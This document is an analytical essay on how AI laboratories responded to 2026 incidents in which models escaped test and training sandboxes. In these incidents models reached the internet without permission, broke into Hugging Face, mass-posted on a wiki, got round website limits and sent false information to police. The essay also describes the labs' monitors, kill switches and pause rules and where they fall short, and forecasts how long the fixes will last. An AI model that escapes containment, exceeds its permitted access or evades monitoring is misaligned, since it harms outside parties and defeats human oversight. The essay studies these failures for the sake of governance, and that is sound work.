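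OpenAI had already tried to fix the problem. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not realise how far the problem went. Staff blocked a known security hole, removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the service that the models had misused and restarted the tests. On 8 July, the day of the rebuild, models got out through the same service by another route. By comparison, Knight Capital went ten months between its narrow fix in 2011 and its next failure.

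OpenAI also had a monitoring system that could have helped. It checks the reasoning that models write out before they act for signs of trouble. The system covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not these tests. Citigroup's block on large baskets similarly covered New York but not Europe. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate mainly shows that the monitor would catch the same behaviour again.

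In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended the monitor to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, though the figure varies a lot from job to job.

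The new rules also give staff 30 minutes to establish that a likely breach of a critical boundary, as reported by the monitor, is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the job. Goldman Sachs had no such default in 2013, when an employee lifted circuit breakers that had tripped for good reason.

### The September escape

An incident soon tested the 30-minute rule. On 20 September a model in training reached an outside website through a flaw in how the training system looked up internet addresses. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If OpenAI graded the alert as the most serious kind, the job ran about five times as long as the rule allowed.

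OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. This was its second costly pause in two months. In terms of the four levels of change, OpenAI had used a control when it cost money, which JPMorgan's managers had mostly declined to do. But it did so within weeks of a public embarrassment, as banks did when they raised hedge funds' margins in 1999.

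In October OpenAI announced that it had moved the training of its most advanced ("frontier") models into an environment with no internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new boundary, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Companies seldom publish faults in their own defences, which makes the account more believable, although OpenAI chose what to include.

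On 9 November OpenAI introduced a kill switch for its research systems. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, whatever program the researcher has written, and it also halts output if the switch fails (OpenAI's *Control Room*). Knight's router had no such switch in 2012. However, the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, so if that accounted for most of the delay in September, the switch would have done little to shorten it.

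OpenAI was also trying to make researchers justify a training run before it continues. A safety case, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, proposed requiring safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*).

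People disagree about what caused the incidents, and the answer affects how long the repairs will work. Many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. A well-built sandbox may hold for years if the experts are right, but if Chen is right, it gets weaker with each new model even if nobody changes it. The effect of the 1988 trading halt also changed without anyone rewriting the rule, although it became stricter.

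### Who made OpenAI report more

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. It had said nothing publicly about an earlier episode, in which its agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that hardly anyone used. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September. A day later OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, and it promised a framework for reporting such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

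In its defence, OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already described (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Fortune (2026) reported that Representative Pat Ryan and a colleague had earlier asked OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident, whether it knew of others like it, and that Ryan said the company refused to answer.

On 16 September OpenAI published its procedure along with six more incidents, the oldest from the previous October. Any employee may now flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, but sets no deadline for complex cases involving other organisations. Under either of the shorter targets, the public would have learned of the oldest incident about 11 months sooner. Outsiders can check whether reports appear on time,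 but not how many cases go unflagged.

OpenAI allowed outside scrutiny of the July incident. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI, published a separate report. Even so, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. The overseers OpenAI names for the controls built since then are its own safety advisory group and a committee of its parent foundation's board.

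### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside tester's environment had an internet connection it should not have had. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another, in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. That month OpenAI also reported incidents at the institute and at a private testing company.

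Starting in April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That spring it also stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. But the company acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had not covered tests of its models, especially those run by outsiders. For most tests, it had checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

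It also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness, because a job continues if staff decide the alarm is false.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a detector that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to common practices, including a sealed sandbox with no internet by default and live monitoring. Testers must also check that each task can be solved, because models that face an impossible task often look for a way round it, which can take them outside the test.

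Anthropic's control over access to its models makes these practices easier to enforce. A tester that wants an unreleased model has to deal with Anthropic, much as a swap dealer had to accept its clearing house's discount rate. Testers can also see whether Anthropic's instructions are sensible, so this change gets more outside scrutiny than most.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had also submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and while staff were using it. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). In August the default of no internet had applied only to security tests, so Anthropic took ten weeks from its first report to extend a fairly narrow change to all its internal tests. The suspension doesn't cover everyday use by staff, presumably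 because much of their work needs the web. It may also be hard to maintain, since Anthropic sells agents that work on websites and will want to test them there.

Outsiders have some ways to check Anthropic's account. The company planned an independent review by METR, and in September it released a transcript of one incident for others to analyse. Anthropic judged that the models had kept to a narrow scope and never left the exercises they were trying to solve.

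### Google, Meta and xAI

Comparable evidence from other large laboratories is scarce. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. None of the 24 comes from Google, Meta or xAI. That probably reflects what the companies publish more than how their models behave, so a count of public incidents would make the most open laboratories look worse.

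However, these three companies have changed products after public failures. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people because it had produced historically absurd ones. Google promised extensive testing before it restored the feature, which it began to do about six months later. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages. Later that month, after a US senator had opened an investigation, it said that it was training its chatbots to avoid such topics with teenagers.

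xAI's case is closest to Knight's. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok kept raising a racial conspiracy theory in unrelated answers, and xAI said that somebody had changed its instructions without permission. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, to require review of any change to them and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update that used outdated code and said the fault had been active for 16 hours. It removed the code. The May reforms covered changes to the instructions, while the July fault lay elsewhere in the software, and the monitoring team did not stop it quickly.

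The table sorts the main changes at the laboratories.

| Change | Scope | Who pressed for it | Who outside can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flattery tests, 2025 | Narrow | Users | Anyone can read published scores |
| xAI's published instructions, 2025 | Narrow | Users and the press | Anyone can read them |
| OpenAI's rebuilt service, July 2026 | Narrow | The company | CrowdStrike, afterwards |
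| OpenAI's wider monitoring and 30-minute rule, August 2026 | Broad | The company, after a public break-in | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers, August 2026 | Broad, for security tests | The company, after its own incidents and OpenAI's | The testers |
| OpenAI's disclosure procedure, September 2026 | Broad | Outside researchers and members of Congress | Anyone can time the reports, but not count missing ones |
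| OpenAI's offline training and kill switch, autumn 2026 | Broad | The company, after a second escape | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's suspension of live internet access, October 2026 | Broad, for internal tests | The company | Nobody named |

The easiest changes to check are mostly narrow. Outsiders can read a score or a set of instructions, but they would need access to a laboratory's systems to see whether staff pause a job when an alarm goes off.

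### Written safety frameworks

Most of these laboratories also publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI said the next month that it was developing one (AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*) and released it that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025.

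OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* kept strict rules for the most dangerous models. A model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" level also needs them during development. But the revision dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, and it let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A safety advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject.

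Google DeepMind tightened its safety framework in September 2025 by adding the risk that a model might resist attempts to shut it down. Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026, replacing its promise to stop training unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough with a promise to publish regular risk reports and safety plans. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if its competitors carried on, an argument banks could also have made for their lower hedge-fund margins.

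In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as required by a framework rule it had written 16 months earlier (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). This is the best evidence so far that a laboratory can keep a written promise when doing so becomes expensive. But OpenAI both sets the threshold and measures the model against it, and it made this decision less than three weeks after admitting the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, half a year after it gave up its promise to stop, so a framework's text is an unreliable guide to practice, since a laboratory may do more or less than it requires.

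In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match the laws of California and the EU (OpenAI (2026)). According to that document, the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Having two frameworks could make the older promises easier to drop, because OpenAI could weaken them and still have a document that satisfies the law. In August OpenAI said it would revise the older framework to include its new safeguards, which would tighten it.

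### Duties to report incidents

Three jurisdictions have passed laws that require the largest developers to report serious incidents.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier AI Act | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 55 |
| Start | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents |
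| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |

Incident-reporting rules do not necessarily inform the public. Fortune reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents such as the one on the German wiki. California's definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody may fall outside it. The European reporting duty is wider. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the wiki incident but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

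Financial regulators have published much fuller accounts. The SEC's order against Knight gave the number of warning emails and the design of each control. Investigators of an AI incident could produce something similar only if the evidence survives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Bank examiners are unlikely to fill the gap, since US regulators left generative AI out of their model guidance.

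The laboratories have asked for more law. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to set security requirements for developers, companies that host models, and users, and to support independent assessments. OpenAI also said it would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Anthropic had said in August that the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. A legislature would still have to turn these proposals into bills.

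A rule that bound every laboratory would weaken Anthropic's February argument for dropping its promise, just as a compulsory minimum margin stops a hedge fund from pushing banks to compete by lowering theirs. The rule could also favour the companies proposing it, because large laboratories can more easily afford monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs.

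## A worked forecast of how long an AI laboratory's change will last

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. A forecaster can estimate the probability that this change will still be in place two years later by looking at what happened to earlier reforms in finance and at AI laboratories. The estimate will be rough, but showing each step makes it clear which assumptions matter.

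### Wording the question

Anthropic said that access would stay off until it was sure it could control its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The suspension could therefore end because Anthropic solved the problem or because its staff grew tired of the restriction, and a single yes-or-no question would mix up the two. Two questions, both for 9 October 2028, keep them apart:

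1. Does Anthropic still keep live internet access off for all its internal evaluations? A saved copy of web pages doesn't count as live access.
2. If Anthropic has turned access back on, does it run a monitor on every such test that can stop a model in real time when the model goes beyond its task? The answer is also yes if access is still off.

The first asks about the suspension and the second about the protection it was meant to give.

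Outsiders will have some evidence. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), so four to eight should appear before the date. METR, the non-profit that Anthropic asked to review its summer incidents, could also report on the matter. Preparing records for METR has already led Anthropic to find a fourth summer incident that it had missed.

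Incident databases help less because a control that lapses without causing an incident would never appear in them. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary and can lead a reader to press reports.

If no public statement or outside report covers the point in the year before the date, the question is void. This rule biases the result, because a company is more likely to talk about a control it has kept than one it has dropped.

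### Three reference classes

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. The reference class for the suspension could be binding rules, industry codes or one firm's voluntary controls.

Binding rules are removed or weakened at a rate of about 2.3% a year, so the chance that one lasts two years intact is exp(−0.0225 × 2), or about 96%.

Only two industry codes are usable as cases, the New York Stock Exchange's curbs on program trading and the new recovery assumption in the copula. Both lasted more than two years. Two successes out of two don't justify a forecast of 100%, so a common correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives three out of four, or 75%.

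Voluntary controls at single firms have a more mixed history. These are the seven that failed within two years or whose state after two years is reasonably clear.

| Voluntary control or promise | State after two years |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan's tighter model review, 2012 | In place, mostly on the bank's word |
| Citigroup's block on large baskets in New York, 2013 | In place |
| Credit Suisse's repairs after Malachite, 2020 | Had failed within about a year |
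| Anthropic's promise to stop training, 2023 | In place, but dropped after 29 months |
| OpenAI's first safety framework, 2023 | Loosened after 16 months |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework, 2024 | In place, and tighter |
| xAI's round-the-clock monitoring team, 2025 | Was slow to stop a serious fault within two months |

Four of the seven held. With the same correction the chance is five in nine, or 56%.

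The sample is biased in both directions. xAI's team counts as a failure after two months, while Zillow's exit from house buying doesn't count as a success because the evidence for it ends after nine months. Leaving out cases like Zillow's makes voluntary controls look worse, but lapses that outsiders can't see have the opposite effect. For example, nobody outside JPMorgan knows whether its model reviewers stayed strict.

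The suspension clearly belongs in the third class. No law requires it, and Anthropic adopted it alone and announced it in a research report. If Anthropic wrote the change into its safety framework, it would probably be harder to drop, because lawmakers increasingly treat these frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). But companies change their frameworks too. OpenAI loosened its first one after 16 months and was rewriting the second 16 months later, in August 2026 (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

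### Adjusting for the differences

AI laboratories resemble trading firms and banks enough to make the comparison worth trying. Both run software that can do damage faster than people can react, and both compete with rivals who may take more risk. Both have repaired the system that failed while leaving the next one exposed, as Knight Capital did in 2011 and OpenAI did in early July 2026. The forecast also has to adjust for their differences, which is easy to follow using odds. A 56% chance is odds of 5 to 4, or 1.25. Each difference multiplies the odds by a number below 1 if it makes the change less likely to last, and above 1 if it makes it more likely.

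| Difference from the starting cases | Suspension | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary by design | × 0.4 | × 1 |
| Commercial value of web access | × 0.5 | × 0.9 |
| New models every few months | × 0.7 | × 0.8 |
| No resident inspectors | × 0.8 | × 0.8 |
| Few firms, moving the same way | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Public incident reports | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| Risk of new law | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| All together | × 0.19 | × 1.56 |
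| Final odds, starting from 1.25 | 0.24 | 1.94 |
| Chance of holding | 19% | 66% |

The multipliers are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the sum.

Anthropic's earlier restrictions were designed to be temporary, and they ended quickly. By 31 August it had resumed, with new safeguards, the outside security tests it paused after the July incidents, and most of the riskier training. The teams it moved to security work had to meet exit criteria before returning to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic tends to lift a restriction once it has met a set condition, so the suspension will probably end the same way. Under the second question that isn't a failure, provided the monitoring stays.

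Anthropic has a commercial reason to resume online tests, because it sells agents that search the web and operate computers, and an agent that works on live websites eventually has to be tested on some. It also has a reason to keep the tests offline. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company admitted its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, isn't yet good enough for those skills. In August, Anthropic had already allowed for exceptions in outside security tests if it could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of bounds. Banks faced similar pressure over a hedge fund's margin, because they gave up revenue every day that they kept it high.

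Each new model would give staff a deadline and a reason to ask for an exception to the suspension. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)), Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). At that pace, with gaps of 84 and 69 days, it would release nine or ten more models in two years. If each release had only a 5% chance of ending the suspension, the suspension would have about a 60% chance of surviving all of them. A monitor built for one model can also fail on a more capable one. At the same pace, a bank that reviewed its models once a year, as the 2011 US guidance asked, would be four or five models behind.

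US bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks, and the law gives those examiners access. AI laboratories have nothing equivalent, but OpenAI has narrowed the gap. In November 2026 four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, began working inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a secure workplace for them, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI invited the groups and could decide not to renew the pilot. At Anthropic, an outside review of particular incidents doesn't put anyone on site who can ask in 2028 why a test is online.

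A handful of companies build the most capable models, so they can watch each other, and several organisations have changed in the same direction. OpenAI moved its frontier training offline. The UK AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of the institute's 43 runs, the model had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Having few firms can also make changes less durable, since one laboratory that relaxed would put pressure on all the others to do the same.

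**Incident reports.** Banks could hide a lapsed control for years, but Anthropic and OpenAI now publish their models' misbehaviour. A new escape from an online test would therefore embarrass the company and probably bring the restriction back. Publication does more to preserve the protection than to preserve the suspension, because the obvious response to an escape is better monitoring.

**New law.** Lawmakers are more likely to require monitoring than to forbid tests on the live web. The prospect of a law also gives companies a reason to keep controls they can show to officials. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors all its internal uses of models with tools, so monitoring is a likely minimum for any rule.

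### The range, and what moves it

The forecast is therefore about a one in five chance that the suspension itself lasts (plausible range 10% to 40%) and about a two in three chance that the protection lasts (plausible range 45% to 80%).

The forecast depends most on the starting chance. With four successes in seven cases, the usual 95% range for that chance is about 18% to 90%, which would put the suspension's chance of lasting anywhere from 4% to 64%. The extremes would be right only if hardly any or nearly all voluntary controls lasted, and neither possibility fits the bank cases or the laboratories' promises.

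Overlap between the adjustments matters less. Anthropic probably made the suspension temporary partly because it needs the web, so the first two rows may count the same pressure twice. Dropping the second row raises the suspension's chance of lasting from 19% to 33%.

Changing the reference class has a far larger effect.

| Starting class | Before adjustment | Suspension | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
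| One firm's voluntary control | 56% | 19% | 66% |
| Industry code | 75% | 37% | 82% |
| Binding rule | 96% | 81% | 97% |

The bottom row is only a rough guide, since lawmakers would be unlikely to write a rule that lapsed when one company felt confident. But it shows how much more durable a forecaster should expect the same control to be once a company can't drop it alone.

### Who bears the loss

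Finance may be a poor guide to AI laboratories because a bank or broker pays for its own mistakes, as Knight and Credit Suisse did. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, much of the harm falls on others, such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police, to whom Claude sent false information about a murder. A laboratory that doesn't suffer all the harm it causes has less reason to keep an expensive control, so forecasts drawn from finance would be too optimistic.

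The objection is partly right, but it overstates how much firms learn from losing money. Credit Suisse lost money on Malachite, and the same weaknesses led to a loss about 25 times as large on Archegos a year later. The people who decide on a control also often don't bear the loss, because their bonuses depend on this year's business. Laboratories do lose something when they fail. OpenAI stopped its most capable training runs for days or weeks while its rivals were releasing new models.

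Harm to outsiders also brings in lawmakers. The Flash Crash hurt investors across the market, and all five of the rules linked to it took effect. Archegos mostly hurt its own banks, and the SEC withdrew the one rule it proposed in response. Two disasters can't establish a pattern, but if they are typical, AI incidents that harm outsiders are more likely to lead to binding rules, which last longer than a firm's own controls. The objection still justifies a small cut to the short-run forecast. Multiplying the odds by 0.8 lowers the suspension's chance of lasting to 16% and the protection's to 61%.

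### Do warning shots change behaviour?

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for a failure that is alarming enough to get attention but small enough to recover from. Some hope a warning shot would persuade companies and governments to act before something worse happened.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw little reason to expect governments to respond well to an AI accident. He pointed out that Covid gave them a strong reason to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and they did not ban it. One weakness of the comparison is that scientists still disagreed about whether a laboratory had anything to do with Covid, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed what their models did.

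In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, imagined a laboratory that catches its model trying to escape. Some staff want to stop using the model. Others answer that competitors are close behind, that the evidence has innocent explanations, and that the company can add a safeguard against this particular escape method. Shlegeris thought the second group could well win.

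*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings, which depend on how a company responds after evidence leaks that its most advanced model is misaligned. In one, the company quickly retrains the model so that the warning signs disappear, and carries on. In the other, it restricts the model and slows down. The scenario describes how each path could unfold but does not show that companies are likely to take the second.

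The incidents of summer 2026 partly tested these arguments. Both companies paused some training, and Fortune (2026) described similar tools at each that detect suspicious actions and can stop the task, which goes further than fixing a single exploit. Yet Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether. On 1 September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, but released the model anyway. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days later, a shorter gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, though Anthropic may have done much of the work on it earlier. So far the incidents have changed how the companies contain their models much more than how fast they release them, which is closer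 to what Shlegeris expected than to what the optimists hoped.

### Will the next fix be narrow or broad?

A useful version of this question is whether a company will respond broadly or narrowly the next time its laboratory's model breaks into an outside system. The response is "broad" if, within 90 days, the company announces a change to a whole class of its work, such as all tests or all training, and "narrow" if it repairs only the faulty system.

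In finance, small or private losses mostly led to narrow fixes, as at Knight in 2011 and Citigroup in 2018 and 2020. The AI laboratories' four most public security failures between July and October 2026 all led to broad changes. Adding one success and one failure, the usual correction for a small sample, turns four out of four into five out of six, or odds of 5 to 1. Those odds are probably too high for the next failure. The laboratories have already made the most obvious broad changes, so the next fault may look like a gap in an existing control that needs only a patch. It could also occur at xAI, whose fixes in 2025 were narrow. Multiplying the odds by 0.4 to allow for both possibilities gives 2 to 1, or 67%, with a range of 45% to 85%. If a voluntary control has a 56% chance of holding for two years, the chance that the next failure leads to a broad change that lasts that long is about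 37%.

### Will a rule follow within three years?

The question is whether, by July 2029, three years after the Hugging Face break-in, the US, a US state, the EU or Britain will have a binding rule in force that specifically requires developers to contain or monitor their models during internal tests. A duty to report incidents doesn't count, because California and the EU already have one.

Of the six financial disasters, only the 1987 crash and the Flash Crash produced a binding rule that took effect within three years, counting only the fifteen rules compared earlier. The correction changes this rate from two in six to three in eight, or odds of 0.6.

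Two differences favour a rule. The first is that the large laboratories are asking for one, while futures traders fought the CFTC's Regulation AT until the agency withdrew it. OpenAI has cited its own break-in as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its later proposal that developers should prove their safeguards work at each new threshold of ability. OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, but it did not specify the threshold or the test. Companies often support regulation in general and oppose the details, so their support merits only a factor of 2. The second difference is that several governments could act, and some already have AI laws they can extend, so this merits another factor of 2.

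The main difference that makes a rule less likely is that the US government has preferred voluntary cybersecurity tests, whose details it had settled by early September, according to the radio station WDEZ. Multiplying the odds by 0.7 to allow for this gives 0.6 × 2 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.68, or a probability of about 63%, with a range of 40% to 80%.

This forecast depends most on which governments' rules count. If only a US federal rule counts, the second factor of 2 no longer applies and the chance falls to about 46%. A state or European rule could still change practice at American laboratories, because a company that must monitor its tests for one government may find it simpler to monitor all its tests.
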